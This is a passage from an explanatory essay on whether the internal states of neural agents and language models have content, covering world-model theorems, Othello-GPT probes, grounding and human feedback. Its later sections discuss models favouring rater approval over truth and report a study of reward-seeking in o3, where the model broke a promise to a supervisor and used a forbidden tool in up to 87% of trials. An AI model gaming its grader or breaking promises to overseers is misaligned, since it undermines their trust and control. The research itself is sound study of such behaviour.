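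A state can still be mistaken without a set-point. If the edited activation has the content "cheese here", it is false, which explains why the agent walks to an empty square and gets no reward. If its content is only "go here", it is an instruction and cannot be false. It may be both, like the worm's signal to move forward. Training gives a reason to include "cheese here", because following these channels earned rewards only when they matched the cheese's position. That reason comes from the past loop that set the weights, since the present loop through the screen would run the same way on either reading.

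### A theorem about agents with many goals

Running right is a good way to reach the coin if the coin is always on the right. It fails when the agent must sometimes go to the coin, sometimes to the wall, and sometimes to one and then the other, in levels where the two are far apart. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that does well enough at a wide range of goals must have learned how its environment works. They were responding to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who held that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can come from loops of perception and action without internal representations.

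A world model, in their sense, gives the probability that each action in each state will lead to each possible next state. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change.
- The agent has at least two actions, sees the whole state of the environment, and always does the same thing given the same history and goal.
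- A goal is a sequence of subgoals, to be met at once, at the next step or eventually, or a choice between such sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.
- For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1, for example, it succeeds at least 90% as often as a perfect agent.

Nothing is assumed about how the agent learned or what is inside it.

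The proof gives the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a hatch with probability *p*, which an observer wants to work out from the agent's choices. The agent must press a red or blue button, then pull the lever ten times. If it pressed red, it succeeds if the hatch opens at most *k* times, and if it pressed blue, it succeeds if the hatch opens more than *k* times. Its first action therefore shows which bet it has taken. If *p* is 0.7, a perfect agent chooses as follows:

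| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* openings | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Blue |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Blue |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Red |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Red |

The agent switches to red at *k* = 7. The observer subtracts a half from the switching point and divides by the number of pulls, which gives an estimate of 6.5 / 10 = 0.65. The observer can do the same for every other action and outcome.

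An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but only by so much before it breaks the assumption about its success. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can estimate *p* with an error of at most

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

Ten pulls make a goal of depth 21, because each pull involves two subgoals and the button adds one. For a perfect agent and a *p* of 0.7, the error is then at most 0.145. With a thousand pulls, it is at most 0.0145. Even if the agent is guaranteed only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the error with a thousand pulls is at most 0.046. The estimate can still miss rare events. If the hatch opens once in a thousand pulls, the maximum error with a thousand pulls is about 0.001, as large as the probability itself.

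Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. For goals based on up to 50 repetitions, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents with 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. However, the agents planned with a built-in world model. Because the method did not use that model directly, the test showed that an agent's choices can reveal its model. It did not show that a network without a built-in model would develop one.

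*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they cannot fully see. It also shows that the agent can be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

### Agents that look one step ahead

The theorem does not cover agents that care only about the next step, and Richens and colleagues prove that no similar theorem could. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to achieve its goal, but not how likely. If two levers are equally likely to open a hatch, pulling the left one is an optimal choice whether the probability is 1% or 99%, so the choice does not narrow down the probability. The agent's choices may still reveal that one lever is at least as good as the other. To learn more, an observer has to give the agent goals that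 require it to compare probabilities over several steps.

### Two models and a second goal

An example adapted from Cifuentes shows how adding a goal can rule out a world model. A robot moves along a track of five squares, with its home in the middle. Each push to the left or right sometimes fails and leaves it where it is. A successful outward push from either end takes it straight home. In model A, pushes to the left work 90% of the time and pushes to the right 60%. In model B, these figures are reversed.

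| What the robot does | Chance of success in model A | Chance of success in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps pushing until it gets home | 100% | 100% |
| Goes to the left end, then gets home in one push | 90% | 60% |
| Goes to the right end, then gets home in one push | 60% | 90% |

If the robot's only goal is to get home eventually, the same behaviour is perfect in both models, so an observer cannot tell from that behaviour which model the robot is suited to. In much the same way, a thermostat can keep the boiler running until the room is warm, however fast the room heats up.

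Now the robot gets another goal, which is to go to either end and then get home in one push. It goes left. In model B, going left would give it only two-thirds of the best possible chance of success. If the observer knows that the robot always achieves more than two-thirds of the best possible chance, the observer can rule out model B.

Many other models remain. In model C, pushes to the left work 80% of the time and pushes to the right 70%, so going left is again the better choice. A further goal can separate A from C if the robot succeeds by getting home in one push either twice in a row from the left end or once from the right end. The chances are 81% and 60% in model A, so a perfect robot goes left, but 64% and 70% in model C, so it goes right.

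### Tighter content, or only a better policy

The example supports the idea that many goals narrow down content more than one set-point does, much as extra connections did for Dennett's thermostat. Richens and colleagues make this idea precise, with an upper limit on the error that falls as the goals get longer. Their result is also more informative than the theorem of Virgo and colleagues, under which an observer can attribute beliefs to any good regulator, even a doorstop.

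Real agents are unlikely to be equally good at everything. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that if an agent is imperfect and acts only on its present state and goal, no fixed failure rate short of total failure can hold for goals of every depth. Small weaknesses can add up, so that an agent that does 99% as well as possible on each of 100 independent subgoals does only 37% as well as possible on the whole sequence. The theorem of Richens and colleagues still holds because it sets a maximum depth, but a real agent's choices may not reveal ever more accurate probabilities as its goals get longer.

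Lu and colleagues therefore assess an agent one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. Good performance on those goals guarantees that the agent's choices imply roughly the right probability for that transition. The implied model may be badly wrong elsewhere, and an agent can succeed even if it is completely mistaken about things that don't matter to its goals. If goals do narrow content, they probably narrow it most where success depends on a few critical steps. The check also requires the true probability as an input, so only someone who already knows how the world works can use it to confirm that an agent's model is accurate.

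The observer also has to know what the agent's inputs and instructions stand for. The robot's controls could run a five-floor lift, just as the little governor could run an engine or a cold store. If the lift's motor failed with the same probabilities, adding goals would not show whether the robot's states were about squares or floors.

A more serious limit is that the theorem is about the agent's policy, the rule that takes it from histories and goals to actions. The theorem would apply even to an agent that consisted of an enormous table listing a good action for every history and goal. An observer could work out the probability that the hatch opens by seeing where the entries change from blue to red, yet no single entry is about that probability. Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan or knows anything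 about its environment.

The policy depends on the network's activations, so the information must be in them somewhere. But different internal states can produce the same policy. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe two simple circuits, each with four switches in two pairs. A pair matches if its switches are both on or both off, and a lamp lights if both pairs match or neither does. One circuit has a state for whether the left pair matches and another for whether the right pair matches, and combines them. The other circuit also has a state for the left pair, but its second state already holds the final answer, which the circuit passes to the lamp. The circuits behave identically for all 16 settings of the switches, so behavioural tests can't tell them apart.

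An experimenter can tell the two circuits apart by forcing the second state on. The lamp then always lights in the circuit where that state holds the answer, but in the other circuit it lights only if the left pair matches. Geiger and colleagues hold that what a state represents depends partly on which procedure the system carries out. They add that if an observer may divide a system into states in any way that fits, too many claims about content will count as true.

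The theorem would also hold wherever the agent came from, even if it had no past, like Swampman. Competence at many goals is therefore evidence of a world model whether or not feedback produced that competence. Someone who thinks feedback gives states their content can reply that in practice only long training would produce such a competent agent, and that this training gives the agent's states their functions. That may be right, but the theorem does not support it over the view that feedback only reveals content.

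The best evidence about a particular state would come from changing it directly and observing the agent's choices across many goals. If the change altered the agent's choices for every goal that depended on the hatch, and for no others, we would have good reason to say that the state was about the hatch. Richens and colleagues warn that such tests risk circular reasoning, because expecting an agent to adjust sensibly to the change already assumes that it has a model of causes and effects. But an experimenter can check whether the choices change in the right way without assuming this. In the maze network, the choices changed only partly as expected. Replacing the cheese channels with ones corresponding to cheese in a different place left the agent's most likely move unchanged in 60% of mazes.

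## A language model trained only to predict text

The maze agent's moves decided whether it reached any cheese, but a language model in its first stage of training has no such influence. Developers give it a passage of recorded text, such as "The capital of Poland is", and the model, a neural network, assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The training algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, calculates an error, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce it.

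The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the next token in the text. Suppose the model gives "Warsaw" 60% and "Kraków" 10%. If the text continues with "Warsaw", the error is −log₂ 0.6, or 0.74 bits. If the writer mistakenly put "Kraków", the error is 3.32 bits, and training makes the model more likely to predict the wrong city.

The model therefore gets feedback, but not through a loop with the world. Its predictions do not change the passage, the next passage or Poland. When a trained model writes, each token it produces becomes part of its own input, which does make a loop, but one that runs only through text. If a state can be about Poland only because of feedback from Poland, nothing in such a model is about Poland. (Most chatbots also go through later training on people's judgements of their answers.)

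### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system with access only to the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They define form as marks, sounds or other observable signals, and meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. That intent is about something outside language.

In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good enough at finding patterns to learn to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that about similar messages.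 Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus has no useful answer.

Bender and Koller gave the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Chatbots now answer such questions sensibly, so the bear example no longer illustrates well what text leaves out. The octopus had also heard only two people's conversations, whereas a language model's training text contains a great deal about bears, sticks and spears.

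The argument's other claim is that even an octopus that answered well could not tell which of two fruits dropped into the sea, a coconut and a mango, A had been calling a coconut. Its internal state for "coconut" covaries with the word, and with coconuts only because people tend to use the word when coconuts are involved. This is the distality problem again, with the word as the nearer cause and the fruit as the more distant one. The link between the two is also unusually loose, because people often write about things that are absent, past, merely possible or fictional, as Williams (2025) points out in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*

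### Maps made from text

Anders Søgaard has defended a reply to the octopus argument that appeals to structural correspondence. A model might reproduce the pattern of relations among things without encountering them. The activations in one layer of a network are a list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. Words with similar meanings tend to have nearby points. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that taking the point for "king", subtracting the point for "man" and adding the point for "woman" gave a point close to the one for "queen".

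Abdou and colleagues (2021) gave three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, prompts containing colour terms and compared the resulting activations with the colours' positions in CIELAB, a three-dimensional system for describing colours as people see them. Terms for similar colours produced similar activations. According to Williams, the match was modest but statistically significant.

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman 2025) reports a related test from 2022 with clearer numbers. Patel and Pavlick showed a GPT model 60 examples that paired a colour's numerical code with its name, all from one part of the spectrum, and then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among the model's three likeliest answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the examples paired codes and names at random. When they rotated the whole colour space, so that every code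 went with a different name but the relations among the colours stayed the same, the model scored 36%. Yetman takes this as evidence against mere memorisation, since the rotated pairs were unlikely to be in the training text. The result also illustrates a weakness of correspondence, because the relations fit the rotated colours as well as the real ones, and only the 60 examples showed which name went with which code.

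Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes on the activations of the language models Llama-2 and Pythia. A linear probe is a simple model that estimates a variable from a weighted sum of a network's activations. The probes could recover where a landmark was and when an event happened. Events fell in chronological order along certain directions in the space of activations.

Word counts alone can produce a map of this kind. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) shows that the rate at which two words for times or places occur together depends mainly on the distance between those times or places. For example, "January" occurs about as often with "December" as with "February", and less often with "July". A model that compresses these frequencies will arrange the months in a circle. The paper proves this for simple word embeddings, which assign each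 word a fixed point, and finds that the predictions also hold for larger language models. Historical dates form a curved line, and places form a curved sheet. People write about neighbouring places together, so the text already contains the information needed to build the map.

Co-occurrence explains only part of what language models learn. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) trained models on speech to children, with separate tokens for words and for things in the surroundings. It measured how much a token for a thing helped a model predict the matching word. Early in training, this benefit tracked how often the two tokens had occurred together, but later improvements did not. However, the surroundings were also represented as tokens, so the result concerns links within the input rather than links between the input and the actual surroundings.

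### The board inside an Othello player

In the board game Othello, each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. In 2023, Kenneth Li and others trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on millions of transcripts that listed only the moves, such as "A4, E6, B3". The model never received the rules or a picture of the board.

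At its best, the model predicted legal moves 99.99% of the time. The experimenters also trained a version on data that left out a quarter of the game tree, the branching set of all possible games. When they tested this version on ordinary games, its predictions were still legal 99.98% of the time. Yetman concludes that the model could not have been looking up memorised sequences, since many of the test sequences were missing from its training data.

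Probes recovered the position of the discs from the model's activations. The experimenters then edited those activations. Suppose a row contains an empty square, then two of the opponent's discs, then one of the player's own. A move on the empty square is legal because it traps two discs. If an edit makes the probe read the last disc as the opponent's, the move no longer traps anything. A model that worked directly from the transcript would still predict the move, because the transcript has not changed. Othello-GPT instead predicted moves that were legal on the edited board.

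The first probes were nonlinear. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the resulting doubt that a powerful enough probe might work out the board itself from a record of the moves. Nanda and colleagues largely removed this doubt by finding that a linear probe could recover the board if it classified discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. Those labels make sense because the rule for legal moves is the same whichever player is about to move. Editing the model's internal states along these linear directions also changed the moves it predicted.

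Later work supports this account. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes how the model updates its record of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. Without labelled examples, they matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, and the features were very similar across models.

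Othello is an unusually easy case because the list of moves completely determines where the discs are, whereas a travel guide leaves out most of Paris. Even so, the match between the model's states and the board does not fully settle what the states represent. The transcripts do not show whether column A is on the left or the right, so the states match a mirror image of the board just as well. They would also match the position if a computer had generated every game and no wooden board had ever existed. The states are most naturally read as representing an abstract position in the game, and the mirror image may be only another way of drawing that position.

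### When a world model is not trivial

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "world model", try to say when a finding like this is more than a by-product of the data or the task. Let w be the state of the world, x the input that comes from observing it, and z the network's activations when it processes x. The network contains a world model if

g(z) = φ(w),

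where φ(w) is a simplified description of the world and g reads that description off the activations. Both functions must be simple. If g could be as complicated as one liked, it might do all the work itself. Three more conditions exclude other trivial cases:

- The model is *learned* if no equally simple function could read the same description off the input x.
- It is *emergent* if no equally simple function could read the description off the network's output.
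- It is *causal* if the description predicts some aspect of the output, including when an experimenter changes the activations.

An older network that predicted the next character in Amazon reviews shows what the causal condition requires. One of its neurons tracked whether a review was positive or negative. When researchers fixed the neuron's value at one, the network wrote positive reviews, and when they fixed it at zero, negative ones. The neuron affected the tone of the reviews without determining the next character.

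Othello-GPT appears to meet all the conditions. Adding up a separate contribution from each move would not reveal who owns a disc, because whether a move flips the disc depends on the other discs in the line. A list of legal moves does not reveal the whole board either. The evidence for the map of places is weaker. Li and colleagues note that co-occurrence statistics already contain a rough linear map of geography, so showing that a language model had learned its map in their sense would take further work.

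Unlike the theorem about agents with many goals, these criteria exclude a program that plays a game perfectly from a table of moves. They also allow for mixed cases such as Othello networks, which use some unreliable shortcuts alongside a world model of the board. The world model therefore explains only part of what they do.

But the criteria do not determine content, because the researcher chooses φ, and the same activations can match both a map of France and a map of how people write about France.

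### Correspondence that explains success

Following Shea, Williams holds that a correspondence between a language model's internal states and something outside the model gives those states their content only if the model exploits it. The model must be sensitive to the relations among its states, and the match between those relations and relations outside the model must help explain the model's success.

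As evidence for sensitivity, Williams cites work by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. When a language model answered a question about the capital of Poland, certain layers added a particular vector, or list of numbers, to its activations. This changed the answer the model was heading for from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, it turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". Adding the vector had no effect in 37% of cases, and in many others it made the capital more likely without changing the answer. Still, the results suggest that the relation between the states for a country and its capital can affect what the model does.

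The second requirement raises a version of the octopus problem, since a text-only model's successes and failures all involve only text. Its task can be described as naming capitals or as predicting tokens. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that keeps answering "Warsaw" then fails at naming capitals but still succeeds at predicting what people write.

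He uses the model's training to decide between the descriptions. Next-token training rewards probable continuations whether or not they are true, so a model with no other training has the task of producing probable text. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière reach a similar conclusion.

This doesn't mean that the model's states are only about text, because a state about the world might be a useful step towards predicting text. Williams gives the example of a model predicting a passage by someone who knows little geography. The model might start from the real capital and then adjust its answer away from the truth.

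Some invented numbers show why training could favour this. Suppose 80% of the documents that name Australia's capital come from careful writers, who put "Canberra", and the rest come from careless ones, who put "Sydney". A model that can't tell the writers apart does best by giving Canberra a probability of 80% and Sydney 20%, for an average error of 0.72 bits. A model that can judge from the rest of the document how careful the writer is can bring the error close to zero. Separate states for the real capital and the writer's carelessness would help, because the same carelessness affects what that writer puts for Nigeria and Brazil.

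But the first of these states could instead be about what careful writers say. The two contents differ only when careful writers are wrong, as they would be for a while after the move to Kraków, and then training would reward the model for agreeing with the writers. Shea's practical test is to find the correlation that would most improve performance if it were stronger, so it seems to favour the content about what writers say. The real capital helps to explain the model's success only if we add that careful writers usually get capitals right.

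Williams leaves the answer to experiment. He suggests adjusting a model's activations to match the real relations between countries and capitals more closely, and then adjusting them to match word statistics more closely. The two adjustments would differ for Australia if "Australia" occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". If the first adjustment improves the model's predictions more, that is evidence that the model exploits the real relations. The test distinguishes real relations well from raw co-occurrence, but less well from what careful writers say, which almost never differs from the facts.

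The closest existing experiment is by Chen and colleagues (2023), who used two models trained only on text, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They used probes to read a city's latitude and longitude from the activations. Moving the activations away from the correct position made the models much worse at identifying the city's country, and moving them towards it helped slightly. Williams has reservations because the experimenters scored the answers by truth rather than probability and never tried strengthening the match with word statistics for comparison.

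Yetman objects to tying representation to success at all. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, but it is still a map of Toronto. However, a printed map is about Toronto because people made it to be. Nobody makes an internal state to be about something, so something else must explain what it is about, and success is one of the few candidates.

### What probes and interventions can separate

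*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) groups many theories of content around two conditions, one about a state's causes and the other about its effects. Under the *information* condition, a state represents something if it correlates with that thing in the relevant circumstances, such as those of evolution or training. Under the *use* condition, a state represents something if it drives further processing and behaviour directed at that thing. Probes mainly test for information, while interventions test for use.

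Chalmers thinks neither condition is likely to be enough. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and use is often compatible with several contents. He also discusses model editing, where interventions can show that a state is narrower than it seems. Meng and colleagues found activations in the middle layers of the language model GPT-J that were crucial for locating the Eiffel Tower in Paris. After researchers edited the relevant layer, the model's output placed the tower in Rome and included advice to fly there. Yet the prompt "Rome has a tower called" did not produce "the Eiffel Tower". The model also processed "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately, as one would expect if the states tracked words instead of things.

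An experimenter can test whether a state follows the word "Paris" or the city by choosing texts that refer to the city without using the word, or that use the word for something else. The same method can distinguish a state that follows ripeness in apples from one that follows redness, for example by using apples that are ripe but green.

| Text | Contains "Paris"? | Concerns the city? |
|---|---|---|
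| We landed in Paris at noon. | Yes | Yes |
| The French capital was foggy. | No | Yes |
| Paris carried Helen off to Troy. | Yes | No |
| The soup was cold. | No | No |

If a state is active for the first two sentences only, it doesn't simply follow the word. The experimenter could then activate it during the last sentence and see whether the model begins to write about the Seine. But no choice of test sentences can separate the city from everything people write about it, because each sentence is itself something a person might write.

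Both methods also need limits on how the experimenter may look for a state. Geiger and colleagues discuss a proof by Sutter and others that, under fairly weak assumptions, one can interpret any network that performs a task as carrying out any algorithm for that task, provided the mapping between network and algorithm can be arbitrarily complex. If such mappings are allowed, even successful interventions prove very little. Geiger and colleagues argue that a good interpretation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs. Linear mappings seem to help with this, perhaps because they stay closer to how the network works.

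### One state and many answers

In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), experimenters showed flags to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes both images and text, and asked about the countries. While the model processed the Irish flag, they replaced the part of its activations that stood for Ireland with the part for Tunisia. Its answer changed from "Dublin" to "Tunis" for the capital and from "EUR" to "TND" for the currency code. The full test used 51 pairs of countries and seven kinds of question, including the continent, the calling code and the internet domain.

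Anthropic found states like this in its model Claude. Once a state for France is active, the model can use it to give the country's capital, currency or continent. The Decoder describes another of Anthropic's experiments, in which replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the model's answer about the number of legs from eight to six.

Such swaps often fail. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) ran 2,400 trials in which an edit removed one concept and added another. Depending on the test, the answer that fit the new concept entered the model's ten most likely tokens in 27.6% to 60.9% of trials. A state may also support only some forms of answer. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) studied the association between Kenya and Africa, and found that the same internal content supported both the names of continents and adjectives such as "African". This sharing was limited when the answers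 were arbitrary codes for the continents. When Anthropic prevented Claude from using its shared states, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, so much of its language doesn't depend on those states.

When a swap does work, the variety of answers narrows down what the state could mean. Reading the state for Tunisia as "Tunis" would explain the answer about the capital but not the one about the currency, and reading it as "a country in Africa" would explain the continent but not the calling code. "Tunisia" explains all of these answers, and it explains several wrong answers about the Irish flag as the result of one mistake. Like a place cell, the state can therefore have fairly definite content even though no single output defines it.

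As with the sentences about Paris, more questions won't separate Tunisia from what people write about it. Even the picture of a flag is a symbol that people chose. (Qwen3-VL-8B and Claude have also had more than text prediction as training, so their states can't show what text prediction alone would produce.)

Chalmers calls it "tricky" to say whether a pure language model's states are about words or about the world. He thinks such models can represent the structure of the world, and that this is easier because natural language already has meanings, which the models arguably inherit. This fits how people use names, since someone who has never been to Tunisia can think about it after reading the word in a newspaper. They don't need experience of the place for the word to refer to that country.

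If a model can inherit meaning in this way, feedback might still matter, but the feedback loops would run between other people and the world. Travellers who went to the wrong city and bankers who sent the wrong currency discovered their mistakes and corrected what they had written. Their corrections reached the training text, so Tunisia helped to shape the model's state. But during training, the model's own mistakes about Tunisia had no consequences there, and it was penalized only for failing to predict what people had written.

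## Language models trained on feedback and connected to tools and robots

A model that predicts text well does not necessarily answer questions well, so developers usually train it further on people's judgements. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes several answers to a question and a human rater says which are better. Developers use many such judgements to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers raters will prefer. The language model then writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

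Feedback from raters can separate the truth from what people usually write. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków, a model trained on old text would still tend to answer "Warsaw", but a rater who had heard the news would mark that answer down. The mistake would then have a consequence for the model, though only through the rater's opinion.

### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that feedback from people can connect a model's internal states to the world. They start from Harnad's 1990 example of someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a Chinese-only dictionary, where each entry leads only to other entries and never to the things the words refer to. Harnad was writing about programs that followed explicit rules for handling symbols. Language models calculate with vectors instead, which are less arbitrary than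 symbols because training fits them to the way words occur together. But the vectors still come from text, so a similar problem arises.

Part of the difficulty is that people use "grounding" for at least five things. A model's state for lemons could have any of them:

- Referential grounding connects the state to lemons.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to states for the look, smell or feel of lemons, or puts the system in contact with lemons through sensors.
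- Relational grounding connects it to states for other words, such as "sour" and "fruit".
- Communicative grounding is the work two speakers do to make sure they understand each other when they talk about lemons.
- Epistemic grounding connects it to stored knowledge, such as an entry in a database.

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the vector grounding problem is about reference. A system could have the other four kinds of grounding without that settling what its states are about. The Chinese dictionary and the octopus's record of the telegraph messages both contain many relations between words. Two chatbots could agree on how to use "lemon", and look it up in the same database, without either being connected to the fruit. A camera provides a connection, but its signal covaries with the light as well as the lemon, so the distality problem returns.

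According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026), the 2026 version of their paper sets two conditions for reference. An internal state must carry information about the thing it refers to through a suitable causal connection, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Text can meet the first condition, because lemons affect what people write about lemons. The second is harder to meet for a model trained only on text, since that training selects states for predicting words. Human feedback may help. If raters mark down the claim that lemons are sweet, states that carry accurate information about lemons lead to better marks, and training keeps them for that reason. This selection happens through learning rather than evolution, which Shea's theory allows, as Landau and Keren point out in discussing language models.

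On this view, a body is not necessary for reference, because a model that has only ever received text can meet both conditions. Sensors are not sufficient either. Developers can train a model to judge whether pictures match their captions, but the model would earn exactly the same reward if an artist had invented everything in the pictures, so it is doubtful that this training selects states for carrying information about real lemons. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that some language models can have states about the world, and take no position on whether those models understand anything.

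### Referential profiles

Rhee accepts that bodies are unnecessary for reference and that relations between words are not enough, but objects to the idea that a word refers through a direct connection to a thing. Nobody can observe such a connection in another person. We judge that someone is talking about Paris because they answer questions about it, distinguish it from Paris, Texas, accept corrections and stay on the subject. Rhee therefore proposes that reference works through a *referential profile*, a structured set of descriptions, memories, inferences, feelings, uses and corrections that lets participants in a conversation settle on one thing.

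People build their profiles partly from perception and memory. A language model has neither, but Rhee argues that it can have a derivative kind of reference. Cities affect what people do and therefore what they write, and training turns the patterns in that writing into numbers inside the network. Mandelkern and Linzen had already argued that the words in training text have a history of referring to things. Rhee adds that this history doesn't explain how a model finds the right facts in context, as it must when "Paris" comes after "Texas".

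Profiles describe that skill well, but they are less useful for deciding whether a state is about Paris or about what people write about Paris. Rhee chooses the city because the causal chain begins there, so people's dealings with Paris still ground the state's content.

A profile also includes corrections, which a chatbot does receive. When a user writes "I meant the one in Texas", the chatbot's next answer changes. But a user with a false belief about Texas could correct the chatbot just as firmly.

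### Truth and approval

Raters have the same limitation, since they can reward only what seems true to them. Truth and approval normally go together, so a state that tracks one also tracks the other. In a hypothetical case, a model can assert or omit each of 100 statements. It gains a point for each assertion the rater accepts and loses a point for each one the rater rejects.

| | Rater would accept | Rater would reject |
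|---|---|---|
| True statements | 80 | 5 |
| False statements | 5 | 10 |

A model that asserted all the true statements and no others would score 80 − 5 = 75. A model that asserted whatever the rater would accept would score 85, but five of its assertions would be false. Training therefore favours approval over truth, but only if the model can predict the rater's errors. If the errors are random slips, the model can't predict them from the statements, and truth is the best available guide to approval. But a model can learn misconceptions that raters share. For example, raters who believe that people use only a tenth of their brains will reject a statement that corrects this every time.

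The model presumably has some state that determines whether it asserts a statement. That state could mean "this is true" or "the rater will accept this". On Shea's theory, the state's content comes from the correlation that most directly explains success. Approval leads directly to the reward, whereas truth leads to it only because raters usually recognise it. This favours the second reading, which counts against Coelho Mollo and Millière, at least for this state. They could reply that training is a causal process, and that when a rater accepts a statement *because* it is true, its truth is one of the causes of the reward.

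How well human feedback connects a language model to the world depends on what the raters do. If a model writes a cake recipe with too little baking powder, one rater might bake it, get a flat cake and mark the recipe down. The model's output has then changed the world, and the rating carries the effect of that change back to the model. A second rater might mark the recipe down without baking it, because of cakes that went flat years ago. In that case the loop with the world was the rater's, not the model's. A third might mark it up for its confident tone, regardless of how the cake would turn out. All three ratings count as "human feedback", but only the first two push training towards states that are accurate about baking powder.

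A record of raters' scores wouldn't show why they rewarded an answer. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), which uses a model from evolutionary theory to study how selection shapes AI agents, represents people's judgements by how often they reward an action in a given situation. That frequency is what matters for predicting which behaviour will spread. But two groups of raters could reward the same answers equally often for different reasons, and in teleosemantic theories the content of a model's internal states depends on those reasons.

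It is less plausible that the states used in making the decision represent approval. Even if a model's only goal were approval, it would need accurate states about baking powder to satisfy raters who bake. Raters also make different mistakes. If one wrongly thinks that salt makes cakes rise and another that yeast is a mineral, neither rater's opinions explain the model's success with both, and the facts come closer to explaining it.

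### Separating the grader from everyone else

Approval can also come from an automated grader, such as a program that scores the model's code. A model that tries to satisfy its grader and a model that tries to do what its developers want will behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026) distinguished these two kinds of model by changing what models believed about the grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on those beliefs.

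The experimenters trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides, set in a world where the grader liked a certain style. Stating this preference in the prompt would not have worked well, because the model might have treated the statement as false or as part of a test. The documents described what was rewarded but not how any AI system behaved, so that the model had no example to copy.

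In early trials, each set of documents described only one party's preference. This approach failed because the models expected different parties to agree. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. Likewise, a model could shift towards the grader's taste because it wanted to please users and assumed they shared that taste.

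The remedy was to set two parties against each other and train two copies of each model. In one copy's documents the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones, and in the other's the preferences are reversed. If R is the rate at which a copy uses double quotation marks, then

gap = R(grader wants double, users want single) − R(grader wants single, users want double).

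A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues converted the rates to log-odds before averaging over many tasks, because a rate already close to 0% or 100% can't move much further in that direction.

The researchers first tried the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three longer sets of tasks, it was right again for the grader and leadership versions, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on average. The researchers think this version's training was too weak to overcome the original model's habits.

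They then studied four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. At each stage they made 36 copies of the model, one for each combination of six pairs drawn from four parties, three harmless features of coding style and two directions. The fourth party was EU law, included as a control because it has little relevance to a coding model. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gaps in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late stages, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on some tasks and mixed on others.

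The same method showed how much a model's honesty depended on the grader. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows the share of trials in which it broke the promise.

| Stage of o3's training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty | Documents say the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
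| Late | 87% | 9% |

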